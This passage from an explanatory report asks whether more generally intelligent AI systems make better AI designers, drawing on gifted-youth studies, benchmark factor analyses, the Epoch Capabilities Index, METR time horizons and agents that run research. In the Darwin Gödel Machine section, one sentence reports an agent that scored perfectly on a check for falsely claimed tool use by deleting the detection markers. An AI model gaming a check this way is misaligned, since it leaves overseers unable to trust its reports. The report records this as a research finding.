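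The most useful evidence about very able people comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY). It follows more than 5,000 people whom American talent searches identified between 1972 and 1997. By about age 13, they had taken the SAT, a university entrance test for students several years older.

Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, tracked 1,586 participants, all of whom had been in the top 1% for ability, for more than 25 years. The researchers grouped them by highest degree (bachelor's, master's or doctorate) and counted how many had at least one patent or scientific publication. Within each group, participants with higher mathematics scores at age 13 were more likely to have one. The grouping controls for the possibility that higher scorers published more only because more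 of them had doctorates.

Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, followed 1,243 boys and 732 girls who scored in the top 1% for 20 years. Those with higher scores at 13 were more likely to earn a doctorate, a high income, a patent or tenure at a leading American university. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) use such results to argue against the popular idea that extra ability makes no further difference above some threshold. Their evidence includes data on over 2,300 participants, whom they divided into four groups by score.

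One reason the threshold idea seems plausible is restriction of range. When a study includes only people with similar scores, the correlation between the scores and anything else shrinks. On a normal distribution, or bell curve, the top 1% begins at an IQ of about 135. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15 points for the whole population but only about 4.7 within this group, or u = 0.31 times as large. Suppose that IQ and scientific output correlate at r = 0.5 in the whole population, with the same amount of scatter at every level. The correlation within the top 1% is then

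ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²) = 0.18

A study of fifty scientists could easily miss a correlation that small, even though each IQ point matters as much among them as it does elsewhere. Ordinary tests make this worse because very able children all score near the maximum. The SAT, taken at 13, is hard enough to tell them apart.

These studies don't isolate the effect of intelligence. The higher scorers may also have been more ambitious or had better teachers, and comparing people with the same degree doesn't remove these differences. The number of patents is also a poor measure of how important or creative the work was. The kind of ability matters as well as the amount, since SMPY participants whose mathematical scores were high relative to their verbal scores were more likely to succeed in science and technology than in the humanities.

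The best-known misses come from a study the psychologist Lewis Terman began in 1921, which followed about 1,500 Californian children, most of them with IQs of 135 or more. William Shockley and Luis Alvarez took the tests as boys but scored too low to get in. Both later won the Nobel Prize in Physics, while none of the children Terman selected won a Nobel Prize.

This shows that a childhood test can miss an outstanding scientist, but it is weak evidence that intelligence is unimportant in science. If one child in a million wins a Nobel Prize, and the chance is 100 times higher for children like those Terman studied, the expected number of winners among 1,500 such children is still only 0.15.

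Scientists also need expertise, which takes many years to acquire. Lubinski and Benbow argue that a study must, among other conditions, allow enough time for expertise to develop before it can show the effect of ability. The SMPY participants who held patents in their late thirties had spent two decades studying and working since taking the test at 13. Their scores predicted how much they would achieve with that training, but are not evidence that they could have done the same work without it.

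### What a correlation implies for a single comparison

A correlation describes a whole group, but the claim about AI designers compares two systems at a time. If two traits follow normal distributions and correlate at r, the chance that the person who scores higher on one also scores higher on the other is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

To see why, suppose two people are picked at random, and let X be the difference between them on the first trait, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The difference on the second trait, scaled the same way, is then rX + √(1 − r²)Y, where Y is independent of X and has the same distribution. If X and Y are plotted as a point on a graph, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The directions in which both differences are positive form a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r), and the directions in which both are negative form an equal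 wedge on the opposite side. Dividing the combined angle of the two wedges by the full circle, 2π, gives the formula.

| Correlation | Chance that the higher scorer on one trait is higher on the other |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.73 | 76% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

If intelligence and scientific ability correlate at 0.25, the more intelligent of two people picked at random has a 58% chance of being the better scientist. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 67%. If the two people differ in intelligence by two standard deviations, these chances rise to 64% and 79%. A modest correlation can therefore help quite a lot in predicting which of two systems is better if they are very unequal in intelligence, but it hardly helps if they are close.

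### General factors in AI benchmarks

Early studies of AI models reached different conclusions about how many abilities there are. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) examined 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They identified three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Together these explained 82% of the variance, although the three-factor model fitted the data poorly, as one would expect with so few AI models. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, so a change that improves one ability may harm another.

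Ilić and Gignac, using a much larger sample, found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests and a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance. They expected to find four narrower abilities beneath the general factor, as in people, but could separate only one, a mixture of reading and specialised knowledge. They called the general factor "artificial general ability" because none of the tests covered spatial reasoning and the models' scores might reflect acquired knowledge more than intelligence.

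Newer studies also find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) finds that the first component explains 79% across 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations, which can include the same model with different settings. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) covers 12 tests of how well models understand physical scenes. The first component explains only 55% of the variance in these tests, but it ranks models almost exactly as general benchmarks do, with a correlation of 0.95.

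These studies provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Zhu and the neuropsychological study both used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Ilić and Gignac used a public leaderboard of open models, as did Kearns. The tests may also be too similar to one another. The *ADELE technical blog* says this partly explains why some results show three factors and others show one, and notes that psychologists needed decades to assemble tests diverse enough to cover human intelligence.

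Much of the general factor also reflects newer and larger models being better at nearly everything. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any test. Including a very wide range of models makes the correlations larger, the reverse of restriction of range. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the first factor's share of the variance common to the tests fell from 75% to 60%. The sample was small, and the uncertainty range for this drop includes zero.

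Kearns argues that the dominant factor in 19 reasoning tasks, which accounts for 72% of the shared variance, is largely a proxy for model size. Adjusting for size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Combining this adjustment with a different transformation of the scores replaced the dominant factor with two large ones, which account for 41% and 36%. But the transformation alone produced almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the loss of the dominant factor can't be attributed to size.

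Krakauer suggests that the general factor has weakened as models have begun to specialise in reasoning. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. However, the later group contains only four models, which can produce at most three components. Even random scores would then give the first component a large share of the variance, so neither the 64% nor the decline is reliable.

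The most relevant test for AI design is whether general ability predicts performance on a kind of work that the general score leaves out. Zhu predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of professional or multi-step computer work from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance, nearly as much as the 81% explained by three separate factors, although release date and scale alone explained 46%. The advantage of three factors also depended on the statistical method, and the plain average predicted better with methods based on decision trees.

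### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score of a model's general capability, which Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. It deals with a practical problem. Tests become too easy within a few years, so old and new models rarely take the same ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows the equation

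score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With α = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model three units above it scores 95%.

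A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. Scores from models that have taken several tests put the tests on a common scale. If one model has taken an easy test and a medium one, and another has taken the medium test and a hard one, the two models can be compared by their scores on the medium test. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The current index uses 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI requires at least four results for each model and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

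The index predicts some things that are not among its inputs. One is a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The evaluation organisation METR measures this mainly on software tasks. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. The choice of benchmarks also seems to matter little for the ranking. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between the ECI and an index built from different benchmarks, across 118 model versions.

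Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe what a model can do. Claude models do better than their overall score predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. The index can also give a low score to a model that excels only in one specialised field, so a model that was superb at AI research but mediocre at everything else might not score highly.

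### One deep ability or many trained together

A general factor could appear because models have one deep ability, or because developers train many separate abilities at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes both possibilities. In the first, developers can only raise the underlying ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the second, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

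That analysis found that the first component of the ECI data explains about half the variance. The second component is only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at working through long computer tasks but weaker at vision and very hard mathematics, and the five highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and computer work, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The author takes this as slight evidence for the second world.

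Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI progress. Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML, which tests models on writing machine-learning code for unusual datasets. Epoch AI notes that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and have trained their models heavily. On WeirdML, models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The comparison has limited power because it includes only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

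If abilities are largely separate, a model with a higher ECI score won't necessarily be better at AI design unless its developer also trained it for that work. AI companies have an obvious reason to do so, so a strong correlation between general scores and design ability could reflect their priorities and could weaken if those priorities changed.

### Why the scale does not have equal units

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Benchmark scores can't establish this, because the distances between models depend on the choice of the logistic curve. If someone replaced every capability C with e^C and adjusted the curve to match, the predicted scores and the order of the models would stay the same, but the distances between models would change. Models at 1, 2 and 3 would move to 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, making the second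 gap much larger than the first.

How fast AI models appear to improve depends on the unit. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to about a 16-fold increase. Steady progress on the index is therefore exponential growth in the time horizon, and the data give no reason to treat either as the true scale of intelligence.

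The choice of tests can also distort the distances. Benchmark designers want tests that separate the current models, and many recent ones involve mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning. As more of these tests enter an index, the skills that developers are improving fastest count for more of the score.

The ECI alone is therefore not enough to test Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in design ability. Testing the weaker claim, that the more intelligent system is usually the better designer, requires only the order of the models, which depends much less on the choice of scale.

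### Why human results may not carry over to machines

AI models can differ from one another far more than human brains do. AlphaGo, for example, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, and no person is that specialized.

Existing models are also not a random sample. Krakauer points out that developers design each model to improve on the last, train models on overlapping collections of internet text, and optimise them for known benchmarks. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and that the population of models changes much faster than the human population. Correlations among one year's models may not hold among the next year's, especially if developers change their methods.

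People and language models are also tested at different points in their training. The SMPY participants took a test at 13 and then spent decades learning their fields, so their scores predicted how well they would learn. Most benchmarks are run on a language model after training, and its scores largely reflect what that training contained. A very able child who has never done research may become an excellent scientist after twenty years of practice, but a model with the same promise has to do the research with the skills it already has and what it can pick up during the task.

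## What AI agents can do in machine-learning research

A program doesn't need general intelligence to improve AI. For about a decade, researchers have used specialised programs to design parts of neural networks, and some of the results have outperformed the best human designs. Most of these programs repeatedly propose a design, test it, and use the score to choose the next proposal. AI agents, which are language models that run code and use other software over many steps, now apply this method to a much wider range of research.

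### Narrow programs that improved AI

Neural architecture search automates the choice of a network's structure. Zoph and Le (2017), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one small network, the controller, to design other networks that recognise images. Their loop had four steps:

1. The controller writes a description of a network, such as the size and number of filters in each layer.
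2. A computer builds that network and trains it.
3. The computer measures the network's accuracy on images it has not seen.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the controller so that it proposes more designs like the accurate ones.

The search tested 12,800 designs on as many as 800 graphics chips at once. Its best network had an error rate of 3.65% on a standard set of small images, 0.09 percentage points better than the best earlier network of a similar kind. A 2018 follow-up from Google gained more by searching for a small building block and stacking copies of it. On ImageNet, a much larger image set, its best network was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the best human design and needed 28% less computation.

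People had still done much of the designing, because they chose the list of parts that the controller could combine. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, combined parts from such a list at random and stopped training the poor designs early. On two standard tests, this did at least as well as a leading search method, which suggests that a good list of parts can matter more than a clever way of searching it.

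AlphaTensor, which DeepMind presented in 2022, searched for shorter methods of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the computation in neural networks. The textbook method needs 64 multiplications for a pair of 4×4 matrices, and a method that Volker Strassen found in 1969 needs 49. AlphaTensor treated the search as a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the problem. Each move subtracts a simple pattern from the array and corresponds to one multiplication, and the player tries to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible.

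AlphaTensor found a method with 47 multiplications, though it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, which neural networks do not use. When rewarded for speed on a particular chip, it found more practical methods, which multiply large matrices 10 to 20% faster than the standard method on that chip.

Programs such as architecture search have almost no general intelligence, so some kinds of AI design do not require it. But these programs depend on people to define the possible designs and supply an automatic score. An architecture search cannot detect that its training images are mislabelled, or choose to have the lab work on language instead.

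### AlphaEvolve and the value of better proposals

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) replaces the specialised proposer with general language models from the company's Gemini series. It keeps a collection of programs and their scores, prompts Gemini with some of the best to generate changes to the code, and tests the results. Programs that score well join the collection.

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that uses Gemini, found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. In Gemini's own training, it made a matrix multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Gemini was therefore helping to speed up the training of later Gemini models. This is recursive self-improvement in the broad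 sense, but a 1% reduction is far too small to cause an intelligence explosion.

AlphaEvolve also provides some evidence on whether more capable models are better designers. It did worse on two mathematical problems when its developers used only a small language model. An earlier DeepMind system, FunSearch, had not benefited from larger models. FunSearch also needed millions of proposals, compared with thousands for AlphaEvolve, and changed only a single short function, while AlphaEvolve could edit whole files. Greater general ability seems to help more when the task gives the model more ways to use it.

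A simple calculation shows why better proposals are valuable. Suppose proposal quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a lab tests n proposals and keeps the best.

| Proposals tested | Expected quality of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

Each tenfold increase in testing adds less than the one before. Suppose a better designer's proposals have a mean of 1 instead of 0. After 100 tests its best proposal should reach 3.51, and the original designer would need about 2,600 tests to match that. The extra tests hardly matter if each takes a second, but no lab could afford them if each takes a week on thousands of chips. Real searches also learn from earlier results, so these numbers are only an illustration.

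### How the research benchmarks work

Three benchmarks have shaped how researchers measure agents on machine-learning work. They differ in how much of the job they leave to the agent.

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, consists of seven research engineering problems. In one, the agent has to make a training script run faster without changing its results. In another, it has to predict the best settings for a large training run from small experiments. Each problem comes with a working starting solution, which scores 0, and a strong reference solution, which scores 1. METR gave the same problems to 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

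With two hours per problem, the best AI agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours in total they scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as people did, but gained less from additional time.

OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. The agent receives the data and a description of the task, trains a model and submits its predictions. The benchmark compares the agent's score with the human leaderboard. OpenAI's o1-preview, using a program called AIDE that organised its work, earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. Given eight attempts at each competition, it earned a medal in 34.1%.

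PaperBench (2025), also from OpenAI, tests whether an agent can reproduce 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference without using the original code. The papers' authors helped break the work into 8,316 small requirements, and a language model checks which ones the agent has met. The best agent at the time scored 21%. On a subset of three papers, machine-learning doctoral students reached 41% after 48 hours of work, while an agent using the model o1 reached 27%. Agents did much better at writing the code than at running the experiments and matching the published results.

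These scores are now out of date. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, many of them based on research work, and the model succeeded on some that no public model had solved before. METR had too few hard tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's ability. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that models usually match or beat the skilled humans tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

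The benchmarks cover only part of the research process. RE-Bench supplies the problem and the score, MLE-bench supplies the data and a target, and PaperBench supplies an idea that has already worked. An agent can do well on all three without having to decide what is worth studying.

### Agents that run whole projects

The Japanese company Sakana AI built *The AI Scientist* (2024) to carry out the whole research process. The system proposes an idea, searches the literature, writes code, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it, for less than $15 per paper. Its underlying language models do not change, so people would have to build any useful method from a paper into a later model.

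A second version produced three papers that Sakana submitted to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference in 2025, with the organisers' agreement. Human reviewers gave one of them, which reported a negative result, an average score of 6.33. That was high enough for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew the paper as planned. Workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference, and Sakana judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard.

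An outside evaluation of the first version by Beel and colleagues (2025) found more basic problems. Five of the system's 12 experiments failed because of coding errors, and its literature search led it to treat well-known techniques as new. Both problems come partly from the abilities of the underlying model, so a better model can improve the same system. In 2026, Sakana's team reported that its automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers produced with newer models. That fits the claim that more capable models make better researchers, although an automated reviewer may reward fluent writing as well as good science.

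Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, took a simpler approach in his autoresearch project of March 2026. A language model acts as an agent and edits the code that trains a much smaller language model. Each experiment lasts five minutes, so the agent can run about a hundred overnight. If the small model predicts text better than before, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old code and tries something else.

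Karpathy ran the agent for about two days on a project he had already tuned by hand. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, these cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, an 11% reduction, or roughly 0.6% per successful change. When a search keeps the best of hundreds of noisy results, some of the apparent gains are usually luck. These gains can't all have been luck, because the changes also worked on a larger model than the one the agent had tested them on.

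The agent did not get better at research during those two days, because it was improving a different, much weaker model. An autoresearch run becomes recursive self-improvement only if someone uses its findings to train the next agent.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Other agents do change themselves, but usually only their scaffold, which is the ordinary software around the agent's language model. The scaffold gives the model its instructions, provides tools such as a file editor, and determines what happens when an attempt fails. Editing a scaffold takes minutes, whereas training a new leading model takes months and a lot of compute.

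The *Self-Taught Optimizer* of Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program that used a language model to improve other programs. The researchers then used the program to improve its own code. With GPT-4, the rewritten versions became better on average at improving other programs, but they became worse with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. The language model stayed the same, so the researchers did not describe the result as full recursive self-improvement.

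GPT-4 was more capable than the other two models across a wide range of tests, so this is a small piece of evidence that general ability helps with design. It also suggests a threshold of ability below which a model will damage its own scaffold, because it makes more harmful changes than it can detect, and repeating the process adds to the damage.

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a programming agent. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. The newer system replaces proof with testing:

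1. It picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
2. That agent examines its own failures and edits its own code.
3. The edited agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If it still works, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

Keeping weaker versions lets the search return to a change that only becomes useful later. Over 80 rounds, the share of real software problems that the agent solved rose from 20% to 50%. The successful changes included a more precise file editor and a step that compares several solutions before choosing one. These changes also helped when the researchers substituted other language models, so the agent had not merely adapted to the quirks of one model.

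The underlying model was frozen here too. A better scaffold lets an agent use more of the ability its model already has, but those gains run out unless someone also improves the model. The experiment also showed a weakness of using scores as the goal. One test was meant to stop the agent from falsely reporting that it had run its tools, and one version of the agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect false reports.

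### How long a task agents can complete

METR's time horizon measures difficulty in human working time, so it can follow progress for longer than a single benchmark. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, used 170 tasks, including the eight-hour problems of RE-Bench. The shortest was to choose the right file in a few seconds, and the longest took people around 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of them and recorded how often each model succeeded. They then fitted a curve of this form:

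chance of success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time people take, h is the model's time horizon, σ is the same logistic function the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. It had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, which is growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year. In a November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or growth by a factor of about ten a year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

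A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, so it can't necessarily replace a researcher for three days. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success was about a fifth as long, which would be a little over five hours for this model. If the same curve still applies, 95% success would require tasks of less than an hour. An agent working on a long project without supervision needs either high reliability at each step or a way to notice and fix its mistakes.

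Measurements are also least certain for the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the collection to 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. By early March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model was close to the limit of what the test could measure, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that human times for the newer, longer tasks are also mostly estimates.

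Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects METR's time horizons more than their trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures under different assumptions, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons changed more. For example, counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. However, METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could bias the trend.

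A tenfold increase in task length also adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks. Some of the early growth in time horizons came from models progressing through the range where longer tasks are barely harder. Like the ECI, the time horizon is better for ranking models than for measuring how far apart they are in ability.

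### Weaker results where the work needs judgement

METR scores most of its tasks automatically, and developers can train models directly on such tasks. For its November 2026 update, METR added tasks that need more judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs by whether they would be useful for METR's own work.

METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives both ratings but also reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, which is hard to reconcile with a rating above the bar. METR's own words describe a model near the minimum standard and improving. Models did worse than people on another task, grading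 philosophical arguments.

METR saw a similar weakness in June, when it gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task. The model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions on difficult software tasks. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks.

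Tests on ordinary work gave similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of its own capabilities index. A high general score therefore does not guarantee work of a professional standard, though a higher-scoring model may still do better work than a lower-scoring one.

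AI agents may perform much worse in real work than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that popular forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in research.

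Part of this gap comes from how the tasks were chosen and timed. METR made sure that people could complete every task in its original collection, whereas employees may give an agent a task that nobody could finish. People also work faster on projects they know. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on software problems from METR's own projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor five hours might take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour. An agent that matches the contractor would therefore have a much shorter horizon if it were based on the maintainer's time.

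Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at similar rates on both. The new judgement tasks are too few to establish a trend.

### Giving researchers a stronger or weaker model

All these results compare models with people or with earlier models. A more direct test of whether a more capable model is more useful for AI design is to give people different models and hold everything else constant. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment of 30 November, did this with two Anthropic models.

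METR randomly assigned each participant either Fable 5 or the older, weaker Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to reduce the running time of the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further on new examples. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, which METR describes as a 1.8-fold speed-up.

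Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of researchers who chose their own tools, because skill can differ between the groups in the experiment only by chance. When researchers choose, the best ones in a company may be the first to adopt a new model, which would make the model look better than it is.

The result supports the claim that the more generally intelligent of two systems is usually the better AI designer, but it covers only one pair of models and one task. Fable 5 is also better at programming, so the experiment can't separate the effect of general ability from that of training on code. To separate them, researchers would need two models that are equally good at programming but differ in other abilities, or a task very different from anything in the models' training.

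The figure of 1.8 also depends on how progress slows during the eight hours. If it slows sharply, a large saving in working time can reflect a small difference in the finished product. Suppose that people with the weaker model cut the script's running time from 60 minutes to 30 in the first 4.4 hours, and only to 27 by the end. The stronger model would then give a speed-up of 1.8 if people using it got the script down to 27 minutes in 4.4 hours, a lead of only three minutes.

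The task had a clear score, and it did not include choosing the problem, waiting for a large experiment or persuading colleagues to use the result. The effect on a company's whole research programme could be larger or smaller. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses different data to examine that effect.

### Shallow and deep optimisation

The combined size of such gains depends on whether they come from shallow or deep optimisation. Shallow optimisation applies known techniques and adjusts settings within an existing design, such as making a script faster by choosing a better batch size (the number of examples it processes at once). Deep optimisation changes the design itself, for example by replacing the training algorithm with a new one, and usually requires a better understanding of why the design works.

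Most of what Karpathy's agent found was shallow. It adjusted the training algorithm's settings, changed the starting values of the small model's parameters, and added a scaling factor that he had left out by mistake. These changes were useful, and he had missed them over a long period of working by hand. But a given design has a limited number of bad settings and forgotten factors, so each fix leaves fewer to find.

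The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time on eight chips, has produced gains of both sorts. Contestants cut the record from 45 minutes in 2024 to under three minutes by the following year. Many records came from small adjustments, but one large improvement came from Muon, a new training algorithm that the Chinese company Moonshot later adapted for its much larger Kimi K2 model. METR (2026) used a constrained version of the contest, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

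A program can sometimes make a lasting improvement to a design without understanding it. In 2021, an automated search at Google tried random changes to the transformer and kept those that reduced the computation needed for training. One of the most useful changes in the resulting design, called Primer, was squaring the output of a simple function inside the network. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun later adopted this change. It takes only one short line of code, which is partly why a random search could find it. Such a search is less likely to find a new architecture, which requires many changes that may be useless or harmful until all of them are in place.

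The history of AI suggests that much of its progress came from deep changes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations one at a time from small models, and the combined effects explained less than a tenfold gain. They attributed most of the gain they could explain to the switch from an older architecture, the LSTM, to the transformer. The transformer's advantage grows with more compute, while many of the other innovations help about equally at every scale.

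Shallow gains still matter. Every new design and chip brings new settings to adjust, and agents can now do much of that work quickly. These gains will continue if people or AI systems keep supplying new designs, but otherwise a faster search will only use up the improvements available in the existing design sooner.

The loop of fast tests that makes agents productive can also cause them to miss deeper improvements. Fast tests need small models and short training runs, and a change whose advantage grows with scale may look useless or even harmful in a five-minute experiment. An agent that keeps only what improves the score would discard it. To keep it, someone must have a reason to expect it to work at a larger scale and be willing to use the compute to find out.

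## Choosing and interpreting experiments

Deciding which ideas deserve a large, expensive test takes research taste rather than implementation skill. Someone with excellent taste who can't program could still direct a good engineer. Without that taste, even a good engineer can spend a month flawlessly implementing a pointless experiment.

Research taste also differs from creativity, the ability to produce ideas that are new and useful. A researcher can show good taste by picking the best idea from a colleague's list or using a ten-year-old method because it suits the problem. A creative researcher with poor taste has many new ideas but tests the wrong ones.

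*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides research taste into strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. Tactical taste is much easier to measure, because researchers working on the same problem produce results that can be compared directly.

### Why taste matters when compute is scarce

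Suppose one in ten of a lab's experiments leads to an improvement, and each experiment takes two days to program and eight days to run. The lab then needs 100 days per improvement on average. An AI system that programs instantly would reduce this to 80 days. A researcher whose experiments succeed one time in five would reduce it to 50 days, even without programming any faster.

In this example, faster programming can save at most 20 of the 100 days, because the experiments still have to run. Choosing experiments better reduces the number needed, which saves both computing time and programming time. *TastyBench*, a December 2025 attempt to measure research taste, cites a similar argument from the forecast *AI 2027* that without better selection of experiments, AI research would soon face sharply diminishing returns because of limited hardware and long waits for results.

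### How TasteVal separates taste from programming

Most research benchmarks give a single agent the whole job, so a low score can come from bad ideas or bad code. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, split the job between two agents. The model under test is the Researcher, which decides what to try. The Coder, which does the programming, is always Claude Opus 4.8. A run has four steps:

1. The Researcher reads the task and describes an experiment in words. It cannot write or run experiment code.
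2. The Coder programs the experiment, runs it on a single H100 (a graphics chip, or GPU, made for data centres), and reports the results without interpreting them.
3. The Researcher reads the report, decides what the results mean and describes the next experiment.
4. The cycle repeats until the experiments have used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours have passed.

Other language models monitor the exchange. They reject descriptions so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions itself, and reports that contain advice.

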